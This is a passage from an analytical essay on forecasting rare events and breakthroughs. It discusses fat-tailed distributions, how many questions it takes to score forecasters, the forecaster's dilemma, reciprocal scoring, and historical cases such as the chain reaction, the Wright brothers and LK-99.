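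There is also reason to expect such tails when something multiplies. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) consider an epidemic that grows exponentially at an uncertain rate. If the rate has an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the number of deaths has a Pareto tail. Modest uncertainty about how fast something spreads can therefore produce enormous uncertainty about its final size.

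They conclude that quantities with α of 1 or less are "simply not forecastable", because past averages never settle down. Even at α = 1.13, an average would need about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. They accept that the probability of passing a threshold can still be forecast, and even that it gets easier to estimate as the average gets harder, but they think it is useless for managing risk. That seems too strong, given their own example of Dutch sea defences. An engineer choosing the height of a dyke wants to know a threshold, the water level that the sea has only a tiny chance of exceeding.

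### Putting the sizes back in

Taleb and colleagues also claim that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the expected impact, but under their own formula it does when the shape of the tail stays the same. If new evidence raises the chance of an epidemic that kills more than a million people from 1% to 10%, expected deaths from such epidemics also rise tenfold, whether the multiple is 3 or 11. The probability could come from a forecaster and the multiple from the historical record. This works less well when the same news changes both, as in the choice between the two research programmes.

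Forecasters could also give a probability for each of several thresholds, or a full distribution. Tetlock and colleagues accept that estimating the risk of a war that kills millions would require full distributions. The second term of Taleb's formula is a sum of threshold probabilities, so forecasts at several thresholds can approximate it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the deadliest new epidemic of the next thirty years will kill more than a million people. Multiplying a million deaths by 10% gives 100,000 expected deaths, and her forecasts for higher thresholds limit how much larger epidemics can add.

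| Range of deaths | Chance of passing the bottom | Chance of passing the top | Least it adds | Most it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | 10% | 3% | 270,000 | 900,000 |
| 10 to 100 million | 3% | 0.7% | 630,000 | 2.7 million |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.7% | 0.1% | 900,000 | 6.3 million |
| 1 to 8 billion | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 7 million |

The total lies between 1.9 and 17 million expected deaths. More steps would narrow this wide range, but even its lower end is 19 times the simple product. Most of the upper figure comes from the 0.7% and 0.1% forecasts, which have the least evidence behind them.

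The advantage of a ladder over a fixed curve is that forecasters can revise each step as an event unfolds. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) lists only three ways for a war to become large: it can start large, last a long time or intensify. A forecaster following a war would see any of these happening and could raise the upper steps.

### Upper limits

The ladder stops at 8 billion because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Taleb says in a footnote that it would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets to match an open-ended exposure, but he also notes that anything with a fixed upper limit has a finite average.

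He and Cirillo use this fact. They stretch the scale of deaths so that the upper limit, the world's population, becomes infinite, fit the tail to the stretched data and convert the result back. The stretching barely changes the recorded death tolls. By Corral's calculation, it turns the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths into 138.7 million. For epidemics above their threshold, Cirillo and Taleb estimate an average of 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million in the historical record. For wars, with deaths scaled up to today's population, they estimate 36.9 million, against 17.7 million. Raising the population limit from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the estimated average for wars only to 40.4 million.

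So the averages are finite, but they depend heavily on how the tail behaves near the limit. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, kept α at 0.62 and the limit at 8 billion and tried several ways of ending the tail. The average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb's method gave one of the highest figures because it assigns too much probability to epidemics that kill nearly everyone. We can't tell from the data which version is right, since no recorded epidemic has come close to the limit. Corral concludes that this shortage of extreme cases is the real problem and affects every model.

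This weakens Taleb's case for replacing forecasters with extreme value theory. The theory is an efficient way to use the largest cases, but it still requires enough of them. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of cases, so estimating an α of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 120 extreme events. An error of 0.1 still matters, because the multiple is 6 at α = 1.2 and infinite at α = 1.

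The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is hard to check for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb list only one epidemic that began between 736 and 1484, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. Corral attributes this mainly to missing records. The sizes and timing of interstate wars fit an unchanging process, but a real change would take generations to detect. Wars that killed more than 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If that rate is constant, there is about an even chance of going sixty years without one. Taleb and his co-authors warn that growing global travel makes the historical gaps between pandemics a poor guide to today's risk. Forecasters can try to adjust for the increase in flights, but nobody knows how well they can do it.

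### What carries over to breakthroughs

Taleb lists the sales of new products as an example of an open-ended exposure, and says that company sales typically have fat tails. If the impact of breakthroughs also has fat tails, we can't tell much about their value from their probability alone.

AI Impacts' ten large jumps give a very rough idea of the tail. For a Pareto tail that starts at K, the usual estimate is

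α = number of cases / sum of ln(size/K)

With K at 100 years, the estimate is 10/17.6, or about 0.57, which is close to the figures for wars and epidemics. But AI Impacts searched for abrupt progress, so its cases are not a random sample, and with only ten of them the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. A modest invention can also produce an enormous jump in a field that had barely moved for centuries, so the tail may reflect slow trends more than important breakthroughs.

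Years of progress are a defined unit, and people can agree on how to count deaths, but impact has no agreed unit. Changing the unit can change how heavy the tail is. If the wealth that inventions create has a Pareto tail, the logarithm of that wealth has a thin one. Someone who thinks each doubling of wealth does people the same amount of good would then calculate a finite average benefit, even where the average wealth created is infinite.

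Many breakthroughs do both good and harm. A new way to alter viruses might lead to vaccines and to a man-made epidemic. If α is 1 or less for both the good and the harm, and neither has a limit, the expected net impact is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but the benefits have no such obvious limit. Separate ladders for good and harm would be more informative than a single net figure, since a net figure near zero could describe either a trivial invention or a momentous one.

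Threshold forecasts work best when most of the impact comes from crossing the threshold. By Taleb's reasoning, if the impact is the same everywhere above the threshold, multiplying it by the probability of crossing gives the exact expected impact. Superconductivity at 77 K came close to this case, because being able to use liquid nitrogen mattered much more than the next few degrees. A forecaster in 1985 could therefore have usefully asked whether a material would superconduct at 77 K, without guessing the exact temperature it would reach. The value of crossing 77 K still depended on what engineers could make from the new materials.

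### How a test could settle it

Taleb and colleagues ended their reply by asking Tetlock's side for rigorous evidence that better probabilities lead to better estimates of impact. New products would be a good test, because there are thousands of them and their sales are easy to count. One group of forecasters could estimate the probability that each of several hundred products passes a single sales threshold, while a second group estimates probabilities for a series of rising thresholds. Researchers would convert both sets of forecasts into expected sales, using the tail of the sales distribution for earlier products to estimate how large the sales would be. They would then compare both results with a third estimate that used only the historical tail and so treated all the products alike.

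If Tetlock is right, the forecasters' estimates of total sales should be more accurate than the historical one, and a company that spread its budget according to them should earn more; if Taleb is right, they should be no more accurate. One or two hits might account for most of the sales in any batch, so the test would need many batches to distinguish a real difference from luck.

A quicker version could use computer-generated events. Researchers would choose a tail, show people 30 cases drawn from it and ask for a ladder of probabilities. They could then compare the implied average with the true one without waiting for rare events. This would test whether people can estimate a tail sensibly from a short record, but not whether they notice when the world has changed.

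## Whether skill at forecasting rare events can be measured

Taleb and Tetlock disagree about how useful better probabilities for rare events would be, but the answer only matters if someone can tell which forecasters' probabilities are better. Detecting that a forecaster's probabilities are ten times too low takes about twenty outcomes on questions that could go either way, but a thousand or more when the events have a 1% chance of happening.

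### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in some class has a true probability of 1%. Ruth gives each event 1%, and Tom gives each 0.1%. Since a lower Brier score is better, Ruth's lead on a question is Tom's score minus hers:

if the event happens: 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.0179

if it doesn't: 0.001² − 0.01² = −0.000099

Ruth falls a tiny distance behind on 99 questions out of 100 and more than makes it up on the hundredth. Her average lead is 0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081. But the standard deviation of her lead from question to question is 0.00179, which is 22 times as large. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.00179/√n, so her lead reaches two standard errors, the usual standard for ruling out luck, when

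n = (2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 2,000

With the logarithmic score, Ruth gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.30 on each event that happens and loses ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.009 on each one that doesn't. Her lead averages 0.0141 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.230, so she needs about 1,100 questions.

The same calculation for other tenfold underestimates gives the following numbers.

| True probability | Tom's forecast | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, logarithmic score |
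|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20 | 13 |
| 10% | 1% | 180 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 20,000 | 11,000 |

These figures are low for a reliable test. With 2,000 questions, Ruth's expected lead under the Brier score is two standard errors, so her actual lead would fall below that threshold about half the time. Twice as many questions would give her about an 80% chance of reaching it. The questions also have to be independent. If they came in groups of ten whose events either all happened or all didn't, she would need ten times as many.

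A short contest can even favour Tom. If each of the fifty or so questions in a Metaculus Cup were about an event with a 1% chance, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the events happened, in which case Tom would beat Ruth on both scores.

People willing to assume that either Ruth or Tom is exactly right can use a test that needs fewer questions. The difference between their total logarithmic scores is then the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the outcomes are under Ruth's forecasts as under Tom's. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test separates two such hypotheses better than this ratio. If 3 of 300 events happen, the outcomes are about 68 times as probable under Ruth's forecasts, so a few hundred questions might be enough to tell who is right. But even if Ruth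 is right, about one time in twenty none of the 300 events would happen, and the ratio would favour Tom by 15 to 1.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

Outside tournaments, hardly anyone counts the disasters that didn't happen. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. (Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

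Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to always predict catastrophe. To show this, they simulate 10,000 partly predictable outcomes drawn from a bell curve. An informed forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome and forecasts it. An uninformed one always forecasts the long-run average. An "extremist" knows as much as the informed forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

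| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on the extreme cases, even though he is by far the worst overall. Asking for full probability distributions doesn't help, because he also scores best on those cases under the logarithmic score. The effect disappears when most of the outcome is predictable, so it does the most harm in fields such as economics and earthquake research, where even good forecasters know little.

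Real forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters lost its lead when they looked only at the most extreme tenth. When they looked only at the quarters of highest inflation, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

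A milder version of the mistake is to sort cases by how they turned out. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether anyone predicted such high demand. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts will look too low on average for such days, because the days with the highest sales are mostly days when chance pushed demand above the forecast. It's safe to sort by the forecast instead, for example by checking what happened on all the days when someone predicted high demand.

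A score can fairly emphasise extremes by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and a weighted version counts only the thresholds above some level. The weighted version would suit the sets of probabilities at rising thresholds that could connect forecasts to expected impact, because it includes every case, even those in which nothing happened.

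In the simulation, the weighted score put the extremist last again. But the informed forecaster scored 0.018 and the uninformed one 0.019, so it would take many cases to tell them apart. The weighted score also fails when no outcome in the sample passes the threshold, because the forecaster who gave the lowest probability then automatically gets the best score. When Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a fat-tailed distribution, raising the threshold made their tests more likely to favour a forecast whose tail was too thin. They conclude that the only real remedy is to score all the available cases, which brings back the problem of needing a large number of them.

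### Scores for yes-or-no warnings

Meteorologists have long faced this problem because they often have to decide whether to issue a warning. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's weather service published 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. He was right 96.6% of the time, but someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

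Many other traditional measures also become useless as events get rarer, because they approach the same trivial value whoever makes the forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, propose two measures that don't. The simpler one uses the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

index = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

The extremal dependence index is 0 when a forecaster warns before the same share of non-events as events, and 1 when she warns before every event but not before every non-event. Finley scores 0.72. In the illustrative figures from Tetlock and colleagues, where each group catches half the events, superforecasters score 0.45 and ordinary forecasters 0.26.

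The index depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms, so it remains meaningful when both rates become very small. Catching half the events with a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.74, and so does catching a quarter with a 0.01% false-alarm rate. Ferro and Stephenson say their measures are also harder to exploit than an earlier index, on which a forecaster could get a perfect score by warning every time.

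The index also doesn't depend on how common the events are. This makes comparisons between forecasters fairer, but the score doesn't show how often warnings are correct. A superforecaster would still score 0.45 if the base rate were 1 in 1,000 and she raised 320 false alarms for each correct warning. The index also needs yes-or-no forecasts, so Ruth and Tom would first have to turn their probabilities into warnings. Since each gives every event the same probability, each would warn either every time or never, and the index couldn't distinguish between them.

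A better index does not provide more data either. If only ten events have happened and a forecaster predicted five of them, her hit rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

### Tails that no score can detect

More questions would eventually distinguish Ruth from Tom, but for some properties of the tail, no fixed number of questions is sure to be enough. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* for all proper scoring rules, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under a proper rule, people do best on average by stating what they really believe.

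Their proof mixes two distributions. Suppose one forecaster states the true distribution, G, which has a thin tail. A second forecaster states

(1 − λ) × G + λ × F

where F has a very fat tail, with a tail index of 0.6 for example, and λ is one in a million. Far enough out, G gives almost no probability to anything, so F determines the shape of the tail. The mixture therefore has a tail index of 0.6 however small λ is. The first forecaster's expected impact is finite, and the second's is infinite.

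But their scores are almost identical. The mixture gives every outcome at least 0.999999 times the probability that G gives it, so under the logarithmic score the second forecaster can score at most about 0.000001 worse than G per question. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under any proper scoring rule, a small enough λ makes the expected loss in score as small as one likes.

Asking forecasters to state the tail index directly doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function makes the true index the unique best answer. Under fairly weak conditions, the index also can't be calculated from any finite set of well-behaved quantities that can be scored.

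This is a problem for both sides of the argument over expected impact. Taleb's correction depends on the tail index, and scoring people's forecasts can't reliably show whose estimate of it is right. Tetlock's side could ask forecasters for full distributions, but a good average score wouldn't show that the far tail was accurate.

The practical damage may be limited. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often want the tail index only to estimate something less extreme, such as the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and such quantities are easier to score. Upper limits on the outcome also help. If an epidemic can kill at most 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance that it kills everyone adds 8,000 expected deaths, not an infinite number. But leaving that chance out would still barely worsen a forecaster's score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*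 (2026), a paper on machine-learning methods that predict full distributions, lists the undetectable tails and the need for large samples among its limitations.

### How people state very small probabilities

Scoring also assumes that people have a stable probability to report, which they may not for very unlikely events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast catastrophes and other long-run outcomes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

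In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of low probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. Their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Changing how the question was asked affected the estimates more than any plausible difference in skill between two forecasters would.

The institute changed two things at once, so the cause is unclear. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suspected that the examples had pulled people's answers down. Another blamed the format, because people usually meet odds in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with events between 5% and 95%. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's own participants were probably less affected, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters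 are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a guess. The superforecasters weren't free of problems with small numbers either. On each of four extinction questions, between five and eight of them answered zero. (Under the logarithmic score, that would earn an infinite penalty if the event happened, although nobody would be left to apply it.)

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the institute's plans for further research. They start from an older finding in psychology that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it. The institute wanted to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. It was also testing comparisons, such as asking whether a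 risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. It is unclear what has come of this work.

Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, a commenter on Morris's post, replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people who rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events will say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, treating every such forecast as 0.001% or more would exaggerate many risks.

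There is better evidence that people can make fine distinctions between ordinary probabilities. In work including *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding superforecasters' estimates to seven steps reduced their accuracy by 6 to 10%. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding it away would not have reduced accuracy.

Rounding would do more harm to forecasts of rare events. A forecaster who correctly gives an event 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Rounding to seven equal steps changes her forecast to 7%, which adds (0.07 − 0.01)² = 0.0036 and makes the score 36% worse. For a 0.1% event, rounding to 7% makes the score nearly six times as bad. But these calculations assume that the forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%. Friedman's data can't show whether anyone can, because they came from the intelligence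 tournaments, which left out rare events.

### Scoring forecasts without waiting

Since outcomes arrive so slowly, researchers have looked for other ways to score forecasters. One is reciprocal scoring, in which an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same.

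Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts nearest the truth, and another that prizes would go to those nearest the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had an equal chance of a prize whatever they forecast. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. People rewarded for matching the panel were therefore about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the truth, and both groups were more accurate than the third.

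These were ordinary quantities, so the experiment provides little evidence about tails. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th. On a measure that used all five, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for the truth. But that measure summed the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so it didn't reward an honest range. A participant could improve her expected score by giving the same central estimate for all five percentiles.

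Reciprocal scoring can also fail if everyone settles on an easy answer. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they agree. They could agree by all doing serious research, but also by all saying zero. The paper shows that one participant whom the others know to be conscientious can be enough to prevent this, if the prize is large enough and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

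Under reciprocal scoring, private information is a harder problem for black swans. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article that nobody has translated. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so she should use it. But if each has a 0.1% chance, there is a 95% chance that they all miss it, and she will usually score better by ignoring the article. In early 1986, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded Bednorz and Müller for leaving their own test results out of their forecasts.

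In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues recommend the method for existential risks, as a supplement to ordinary scores. It can identify people who understand what other skilled forecasters think, but those forecasters may all be wrong. In the XPT, people who were very worried about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts of the risk would be, but that error doesn't show that they were mistaken about AI.

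An organiser can check whether forecasts contradict each other without knowing outcomes or convening a panel. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 chance in each of the next fifty years, she can't consistently give it a 5% chance over the whole period, because 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ is only 0.5%. With AI forecasters, an organiser could run thousands of such checks in a day. The checks are good at exposing people who haven't thought about the numbers, and the graduates in the XPT's public survey would have failed them badly. But a contradiction doesn't show which figure is wrong, and a forecaster whose yearly figures were all ten times too low could still pass every check.

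Pooling is the only one of these substitutes that uses real outcomes. An organiser collects many unlikely events from different fields and scores the forecasts together. AI forecasts are cheap enough for this. The hard part is finding 2,000 unlikely events that are independent and will be settled soon. Product recalls, volcanic eruptions, upsets in minor elections and record-breaking weather could supply some of them. A forecaster who did well would have shown that events she puts at 1% happen about one time in a hundred.

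A forecaster whose forecasts of rare events are well calibrated hasn't necessarily shown that she can tell one unlikely event from another, since she could get the same result by giving every event the base rate. Pooling forecasts to check calibration also becomes impractical at very low probabilities, because too few of the events happen. If each event has a one-in-a-million chance, it would take 20 million questions to see about twenty happen.

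It's also doubtful that skill at forecasting recalls and eruptions would carry over to breakthroughs, because a technology that nobody has built has no long record like theirs from which to take a base rate. Accuracy on near-term questions may not settle arguments about distant ones, since people's short-run accuracy in the XPT had little connection to their views on long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more when the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But most forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were very low, so if no catastrophe happens, those questions will barely distinguish a forecaster who said 0.1% from one who said 0.001%.

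## Whether breakthroughs give signs in advance

A technology that nobody has built has no track record, but there may still be signs that it is coming. If so, a forecaster could start from a base rate and raise it for the few technologies that show them. How far she should raise it depends on how often the same sign appears when nothing follows:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign if a breakthrough is coming) / P(sign if it is not)

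Suppose a forecaster gives a project a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, and rapid progress precedes 80% of breakthroughs but also occurs in 40% of projects that come to nothing. Seeing rapid progress should then raise her estimate only to about 2%. Famous stories about missed breakthroughs can help estimate the 80% figure but not the 40%, because they leave out the projects that failed.

### Moonshine

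On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of power from the atom were "moonshine". The next day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out in London. How wrong Rutherford was depends on what he said, though people often tell the story as an expert's blunder.

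Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote Rutherford as ruling out atomic energy only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Times's report, reproduced on the website Today in Science History, does not include this condition. According to a 1939 biography, he added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. The cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) went further, claiming that experiments had proved hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine. Rutherford was right if he included the condition, but otherwise he was making a forecast about all future physics, and it was wrong.

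He had good reasons for doubt. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. With protons of one million electronvolts each,

energy out / energy in = 17 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1 / 6,000,000

The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence called this "purely a matter of marksmanship", but the marksmanship had to improve six-million-fold just to break even.

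Szilard's idea made it much less important to hit nuclei accurately. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would supply the neutrons for two more. After about 80 doublings, the chain would have split roughly as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard needed no secret information to think of this. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, and the Times article briefly mentioned using neutrons to transform nuclei. But Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way.

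Experts still disagreed in January 1936. Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones using little energy. Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant the goal of useful energy seemed.

In 1933, someone who knew what both Rutherford and Szilard knew could reasonably have given a working chain reaction within ten years a probability of perhaps 5%. Physicists agreed that atoms contained the energy, and the neutron offered a new way to release it, but nobody had identified a suitable element. Enthusiasm was little evidence that a breakthrough was near, because people had been predicting atomic energy since 1903. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after people had travelled to the moon. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942.

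### Four years of misread evidence

Szilard spent most of the 1930s looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements and hoped that the chemist Chaim Weizmann could raise £2,000 for the work, but Weizmann couldn't. In 1938 Szilard's experiments ruled out indium as well. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent on the chain reaction, and asked to withdraw it.

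That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium nuclei split, which was the missing piece for a chain reaction. Szilard, who had believed in the chain reaction more than anyone but had just given up on it, heard about the finding in January and cabled London to ignore his letter.

The American Nuclear Society says that Leo Szilard's concept of a nuclear chain reaction worked the first time anyone tried it, in 1942. This leaves out Szilard's failed attempts with beryllium and indium, and the dozens of experimental uranium and graphite piles that Fermi's team built beforehand.

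Evidence of fission was in the journals for years before its discovery. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, and later groups in Berlin and Paris, fired neutrons at uranium and found a confusing range of radioactive products. They thought most of these were new elements heavier than uranium and some were radium. Hahn and Strassmann used barium, the standard carrier, to draw the supposed radium out of solution. They then couldn't separate the two because the "radium" was barium.

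Badash and colleagues find no speculation about splitting heavy nuclei in the forty years of public debate they survey. The German chemist Ida Noddack did suggest it in a chemistry journal in 1934, but the leading groups didn't follow it up. When Bohr heard the explanation of fission in January 1939, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been! We ought to have seen that before."

A forecaster reading those journals in 1937 would have seen that several good laboratories were getting odd results from uranium. But most odd results have dull explanations, and physicists already had an exciting but wrong explanation for these.

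### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard expected the fragments of a split uranium nucleus to give off neutrons, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. A nucleus of uranium-235 that has absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. The most common forms of barium and krypton, two possible fragments, together have 92 protons but only 130 neutrons. Some of the surplus neutrons might fly out, or they might all turn into protons inside the fragments.

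In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls asking the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that fission could lead to bombs. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked why, he said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

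Fermi's figure is unusual in these stories because it is a number, but it isn't clear what it was the probability of. As the chance that fission releases neutrons, 10% looks too low. Robert Oppenheimer took only minutes to suggest that it should, once he had seen evidence of fission. As the chance of a chain reaction, 10% is easier to defend. A chain reaction keeps going only if

neutrons released per fission × share of them that cause another fission ≥ 1

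Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so at least 40% of them must cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Fermi and Szilard thought a mixture of uranium and water would work until a visitor, George Placzek, showed them it would not.

Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, gave another reason for doubt. If uranium could sustain a chain reaction, he thought, the natural deposits would already have done so. Rutherford had once made a similar argument, saying that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. (It had. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit in Gabon had run as a natural reactor about two billion years earlier.)

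Szilard and Walter Zinn settled the question about neutrons on 3 March 1939, when they detected them in a single afternoon using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. The radium sat in a block of beryllium, which gives off slow neutrons when gamma rays hit it. Szilard had helped to discover that effect in 1934, so the experiment was probably possible nearly five years earlier. Nobody had enough reason to try it with uranium then, which shows that a low estimated probability can keep people from looking for the evidence that would raise it.

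All this comes from Szilard, who was on the winning side of the argument and told the story about twenty years later. Fermi may have remembered it differently.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In August 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests in North Carolina, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. Wilbur admitted to the prediction in a speech in France in 1908.

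If Wilbur meant an even chance of success within fifty years, with the same chance every year, he was giving success only about a 3% chance of coming within the 28 months it took. He had reason to be pessimistic, because the 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift he had calculated from published tables. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings and drew up better tables. Their next glider flew more than 600 feet under control.

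The signs of powered flight were clear at least a year in advance, but only to the Wright brothers and a few of their friends. By the end of 1902, the Wrights had good reason to expect success within a year or two. After a rival machine built by Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac in October 1903, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Its writers had seen Langley's failure but not the Wrights' measurements. A survey of experts would also have missed the signs unless it included someone who knew about the Wrights' progress.

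### A false alarm: LK-99

In July 2023 a group in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. They showed its resistance falling sharply and a small sample partly floating above a magnet. Within days a calculation from an American national laboratory seemed to make the claim more plausible, and a Chinese team posted a video of its own small sample floating.

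Prediction-market prices on whether other laboratories would confirm the LK-99 claim rose to about even odds in the first days of August, then fell to a few per cent by the middle of the month. Other laboratories had found that an impurity, copper sulphide, caused the drop in resistance, and that pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators.

This doesn't show that the markets were bad forecasters. Suppose their prices are perfectly calibrated and a claim starts at 20%. Today's price must equal the average of later prices, so the chance that the claim ever reaches 50% is at most 20/50, or 40%. Half of the claims that reach 50% will turn out to be false. So up to one in five claims that start at 20% could rise to 50% and then collapse.

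Even so, 50% was probably too high. Other groups had recently announced room-temperature superconductors, and *Nature* had already retracted one of their papers. To move a forecaster from 2% to 50%, the new evidence would have had to be 49 times as likely if the material were a superconductor as if it were not. A floating speck is weaker evidence than that, because some ordinary magnetic materials can also partly float.

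The real breakthrough of 1986 looked much like LK-99 at first, and in both cases other laboratories settled whether the claim was true by repeating the work. For LK-99 that took only weeks, so forecasters had little time to be useful.

### Predicting which ideas will meet

Maillart and colleagues looked for signs in the scientific literature as a whole. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue that tags each research paper with concepts from a fixed list. For every year from 1990 to 2023, they drew a network of quantum computing concepts, linking two concepts if enough papers mentioned both. They trained a program to predict which pairs would be linked one to five years later.

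Its most useful clue at short range was a score based on shared neighbours:

score = sum of 1 / ln(n) over every concept linked to both

Here n is the number of concepts linked to the shared neighbour. A shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43, and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14, so two concepts that share a neighbour with few links are more likely to become linked than two that share a neighbour with many.

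The program's AUC was about 0.95. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures discrimination. Pick at random one pair of concepts that ended up linked and one that didn't. The AUC is the probability that the program gave the linked pair the higher score, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier model of hits and false alarms, then

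AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3. The superforecasters in Tetlock's illustration, with a d′ of 1, would have an AUC of 0.76.

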